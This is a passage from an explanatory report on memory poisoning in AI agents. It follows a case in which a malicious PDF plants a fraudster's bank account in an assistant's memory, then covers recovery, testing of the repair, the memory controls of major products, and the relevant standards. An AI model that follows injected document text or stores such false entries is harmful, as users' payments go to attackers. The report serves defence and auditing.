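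Shen and colleagues designed the conflict rule for genuine policy changes. In the supplier case, it would have withheld the real account because the fraudster's was newer.

Deletion can also be incomplete, which was a risk in early versions of REMORA. Shen and colleagues note that the survey by Lin and colleagues lists verified forgetting (proof that nothing remains after a deletion) as an open problem.

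### Going back to an earlier snapshot

If the false entries have spread too far to trace, the investigator can restore a copy of the store from before the attack. Tan and colleagues suggest this when a store has too many poisoned records for MemAudit to handle. Restoring the copy removes every entry derived from the false ones at once, including those that no graph recorded.

Restoring a snapshot also erases everything the agent has learned since it was taken. Suppose the assistant saves 20 entries a day and the investigator restores the snapshot from 2 March on the evening of 31 March. The store loses 580 entries. If ten of them came from the PDF, 570 good memories are lost too. Facts that changed during March also revert to their earlier values, so the assistant might send a parcel to the worker's old address.

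A system with good records can recover much of this by restoring the snapshot and then adding back the later entries that have no link to the PDF. If its lineage records are incomplete, it can run extraction again on the raw conversations from March, leaving out the PDF and the messages based on it. That takes many model calls, and the new entries may contain new errors. In either case, the system must repeat any deletions that users requested in March, or the snapshot will bring back the deleted information.

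The investigator also needs a clean snapshot. A company that keeps snapshots for two weeks would have none from before 3 March, and with slow drift there may be no clear date when the trouble began. Restoring the store doesn't undo anything outside it. The money is still in the fraudster's account, and any email that repeated the account number is still in someone's inbox.

### Testing the repair

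The obvious test of the repair is to replay the March payment in the simulated environment and see where the money goes, but one good result is only weak evidence that the repair worked. In the 2,614 simulated attacks, behaviour could look worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A repaired agent could pass the test during one of these quieter stages and still misbehave later.

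The number of tests matters too. In MemoryDojo's fullest stores, the attacker's text affected at most about 5% of later tasks. At a 5% rate, an affected agent would pass 20 independent tests in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It takes 59 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

The investigator should therefore vary the request, run several sessions in a row with memory writing on, and check both the payments and the new memory entries. Including ordinary tasks would show whether the repair removed something the worker needs. The test environment should also contain every document the real agent can still open, because some of Leong's agents followed the malicious memo even without their memories. If PDF 41 is still in the worker's files, the next request to summarise the supplier's documents could put the same false entry back into the store.

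## What can users and auditors of deployed products see?

The investigator in the last section had logs, snapshots and a copy of the system to experiment on. An office worker with an ordinary subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot can see only what the provider shows. To judge the entry "User pays this supplier at the new account", the worker would need to see the entry, the passage it came from, when and why the system wrote it, and which answers used it.

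### ChatGPT: a list, a summary and sources

ChatGPT's older memory is a list of saved memories, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as details that users ask ChatGPT to remember or that it saves as useful context. Users can read and delete each one, and some plans offer search and version history. The supplier entry would be one line in this list. OpenAI doesn't describe any link from an entry to the chat it came from, so the worker might have to search for the conversation.

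The newer memory replaces the list with a summary page, which gives an overview of the memories that ChatGPT now curates in the background. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers in the US began to receive the newer memory on 4 June 2026, with other users to follow. Users can type a correction, highlight a passage to change it, or switch back to the old list.

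The summary is incomplete by design. OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The supplier entry could therefore affect an answer without appearing on the page. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail, but a model also writes that reply and could leave out the same entry.

OpenAI introduced a feature called memory sources on 5 May 2026. An icon below a personalised answer opens a list of the saved memories, past chats and custom instructions that helped to personalise it. Plus and Pro subscribers may also see files and emails from a connected Gmail account. Users can open a source, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark a source as not relevant.

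This list is the closest ChatGPT comes to showing where a memory came from. If the worker asks about the supplier, the list could point to the chat of 3 March or to the PDF. But it names only whole chats and files, so the worker would still have to find the relevant sentence. OpenAI also says the list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

When a user shares a conversation through a link, ChatGPT leaves out the sources. This protects the user's other chats, but an investigator who receives the link can't see where the answer came from. The user would have to send the sources separately, for example as screenshots.

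### Hiding a detail does not delete its source

ChatGPT offers several ways to remove a remembered detail, but most leave a copy somewhere. The table applies OpenAI's descriptions of these methods to the supplier case.

| What the worker does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the new account less often | The chat, the PDF and any other source |
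| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT no longer uses that memory to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log at OpenAI for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the chat of 3 March | The original conversation is gone | Any saved memory made from it, and the PDF in the file library |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The memories in the summary are gone and memory is off | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the worker turns memory back on |
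| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT can't read further emails | Past chats that already used an email |

Hiding a memory may be enough if it records a hobby the worker has given up, but not if it contains a fraudster's bank account. To remove the account details completely, the worker has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and the PDF, then check the summary, archived chats and connected apps for other copies.

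Deleting everything also destroys evidence. If the worker deletes the chat and the PDF but overlooks the saved memory, the false entry survives and nobody can trace it. Saving copies of the chat, the PDF and the list of sources before deleting anything would be safer.

### How do the other products compare?

The next table also includes two services for developers. "Unclear" marks questions without a confirmed answer. The companies change these products often, and some controls depend on the user's plan or country.

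| Product | The entry | Its source passage | When and why it was written | Which answer used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | Yes | No direct link described | Version history on some plans, no reason | Sources may list it |
| ChatGPT, memory summary | Overview only | No direct link described | Not described | Sources may list the chats or files behind it |
| Claude | Yes, by topic | No direct link described | Not described | Citations for past-chat searches only |
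| Gemini | Saved details and a summary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories | Unclear | Notice when Copilot saves it, no audit log entry | Unclear |
| Mem0 | Yes | Only if the developer adds a link | Time and type of change, no reason | Only if the application logs it |
| Claude Managed Agents | Yes | The session, not the passage | Agent and session, no reason | Unclear |

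Claude probably gives users the clearest view of the memory entries themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds topics to its memory during a chat, and everything it remembers is in a list of short files. Users can read, edit or delete each file. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the current version of Claude's memory to 25 August 2026.

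According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude also links to the original chats when it searches past conversations. Anthropic doesn't describe such links for the topic files. A worker who found the supplier entry in a topic file could correct it but would have to look for the 3 March chat separately.

Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even if a user asks it to. This rule should keep the fraudster's number out, but it wouldn't by itself exclude the supplier entry, which doesn't contain a number. Without the number, the worker would also find it harder to compare the entry with the supplier's real details.

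The new version of Claude's memory lets users manage entries one by one, but deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories made from it. In the older version, which a few organisations still use, information from a deleted chat disappears from the memory summary within 24 hours. Saved memories in ChatGPT and Copilot can also outlast the chats they came from.

Auditors see less than users. On Claude's Enterprise plans, the audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the whole organisation, but not when a member edits a memory. Owners can't view or edit a member's individual memories in the product, although standard exports of conversation history include them. Comparing two exports could show that the supplier entry had changed, but the log wouldn't show whether the worker had edited it.

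Administrators can search the memories that Microsoft 365 Copilot saves. Microsoft (2026) says that Copilot automatically saves key information from chats, and later merges related memories and updates outdated ones. Users see a "Memory updated" notice when Copilot has saved something, and they can view and remove saved memories in their settings.

Copilot keeps these memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. According to Microsoft's guidance, administrators can search this folder with eDiscovery, a tool for finding records in legal cases and investigations. The search covers both saved memories and details that Copilot inferred from past chats, so an auditor could find the supplier entry without the worker's help.

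However, the company's audit log doesn't record memory actions. If Copilot had merged the supplier entry with an older one, the auditor might find only the merged entry. Administrators also can't restrict what Copilot adds to memory, and the company's retention policies don't apply to it, so a rule that deletes chats after three months would leave the memories in place.

Gemini keeps details that users ask it to remember, such as not owning a car. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to find, edit and delete them. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), eligible users can also review and change a memory summary. Google mentions this option alongside the right some privacy laws give people to have inaccurate personal data corrected. As with ChatGPT, deletion has limits, because Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up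 to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

Developers can often see more. Mem0 has a history function that returns an entry's old and new text, with the type and time of each change. For the supplier entry, the history would probably show only its addition on 3 March, because Mem0 no longer rewrites entries by default. The developer would know when the entry was added, but not why the model saved it.

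### Why a list of sources is not proof of cause

Suppose the worker asks ChatGPT which account to use for the supplier. The answer gives the fraudster's account, and its list of sources contains a saved memory and the chat of 3 March. ChatGPT may have relied on either source, on both, or on something not listed.

A model can also receive a memory and ignore it, as GPT-5.4 often did in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. A list of everything retrieved would have included the ignored memories.

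A memory can also influence an answer indirectly. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better web search query, for example by adding a user's location or diet to a search for restaurants. The answer may then rely on web pages that ChatGPT would not have found without the memory. OpenAI doesn't say whether the list of sources would then include the memory. It also doesn't say whether the list is a software log of what the system retrieved or text generated by the model, which would be weaker evidence.

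The worker can do a rough test with ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't create or update memories. Before the first message, users can choose whether the chat draws on their memories, custom instructions and plugins. The worker could ask the same question several times with these turned on and several times with them off. If the fraudster's account appears only when they are on, something in that group is probably responsible. Identifying the entry would still take the one-at-a-time removals described in the last section. Claude has a similar switch that turns off memory for a single chat.

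When memory sources came out, VentureBeat also criticised them because they can conflict with a company's own records. Companies that build their own AI systems usually log what those systems retrieve so that they can trace failures. ChatGPT's list is separate from these logs. If the two differ, the company has what VentureBeat calls a "competing context log" and may not know which record to believe. VentureBeat advises companies to decide in advance which one to rely on. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told VentureBeat that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

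VentureBeat doesn't report any case of such a conflict. OpenAI introduced the feature on its consumer plans, where there is often no company log to compare with the listed sources. The concern is more realistic for a company that connects its document system to ChatGPT. The company's log might show that ChatGPT fetched the supplier's PDF, while the listed sources included only a saved memory. Both records could be accurate, because fetching a document and personalising an answer are different events.

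### What do outside standards and laws require?

Two widely used but non-binding security references cover memory poisoning. The EU's AI Act legally requires some AI systems to keep logs.

| Document | Binding? | What it covers | Does it expressly mention memory provenance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, category ASI06 | No | Risks and protections for agent memory | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, technique AML.T0080 | No | A type of attack | No |
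| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | Automatic logs of events | No |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list recommends checking content before an agent stores it, recording where memories come from, and keeping snapshots so that a company can undo an attack. It also warns against automatically feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory. None of the consumer products above is described as linking every memory to its source passage, although ChatGPT's sources partly do this.

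MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that gives security teams common names for what they find. Microsoft's report on the "Summarize with AI" links described earlier classifies the hidden prompt as prompt injection (AML.T0051) and its lasting effect as the memory form of "AI Agent Context Poisoning" (AML.T0080.000). The report also calls AML.T0080 "Memory Poisoning", but the technique is broader, since an attacker can poison an agent's context without changing its long-term memory. Using these labels helps a company report an attack, but doesn't require it to record where its agent's memories came from.

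Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For an agent with memory, these logs could reasonably include each write and retrieval, but the article doesn't mention agent memory.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for these areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

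An assistant that summarises a supplier's documents and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would. The Act requires companies to keep the screening assistant's logs for at least six months, but its memories might last longer than the logs. If the assistant stored a false note about an applicant in March and used it to reject them in October, a company that kept logs for only six months could examine the rejection but would no longer have the record of how the note got into memory.
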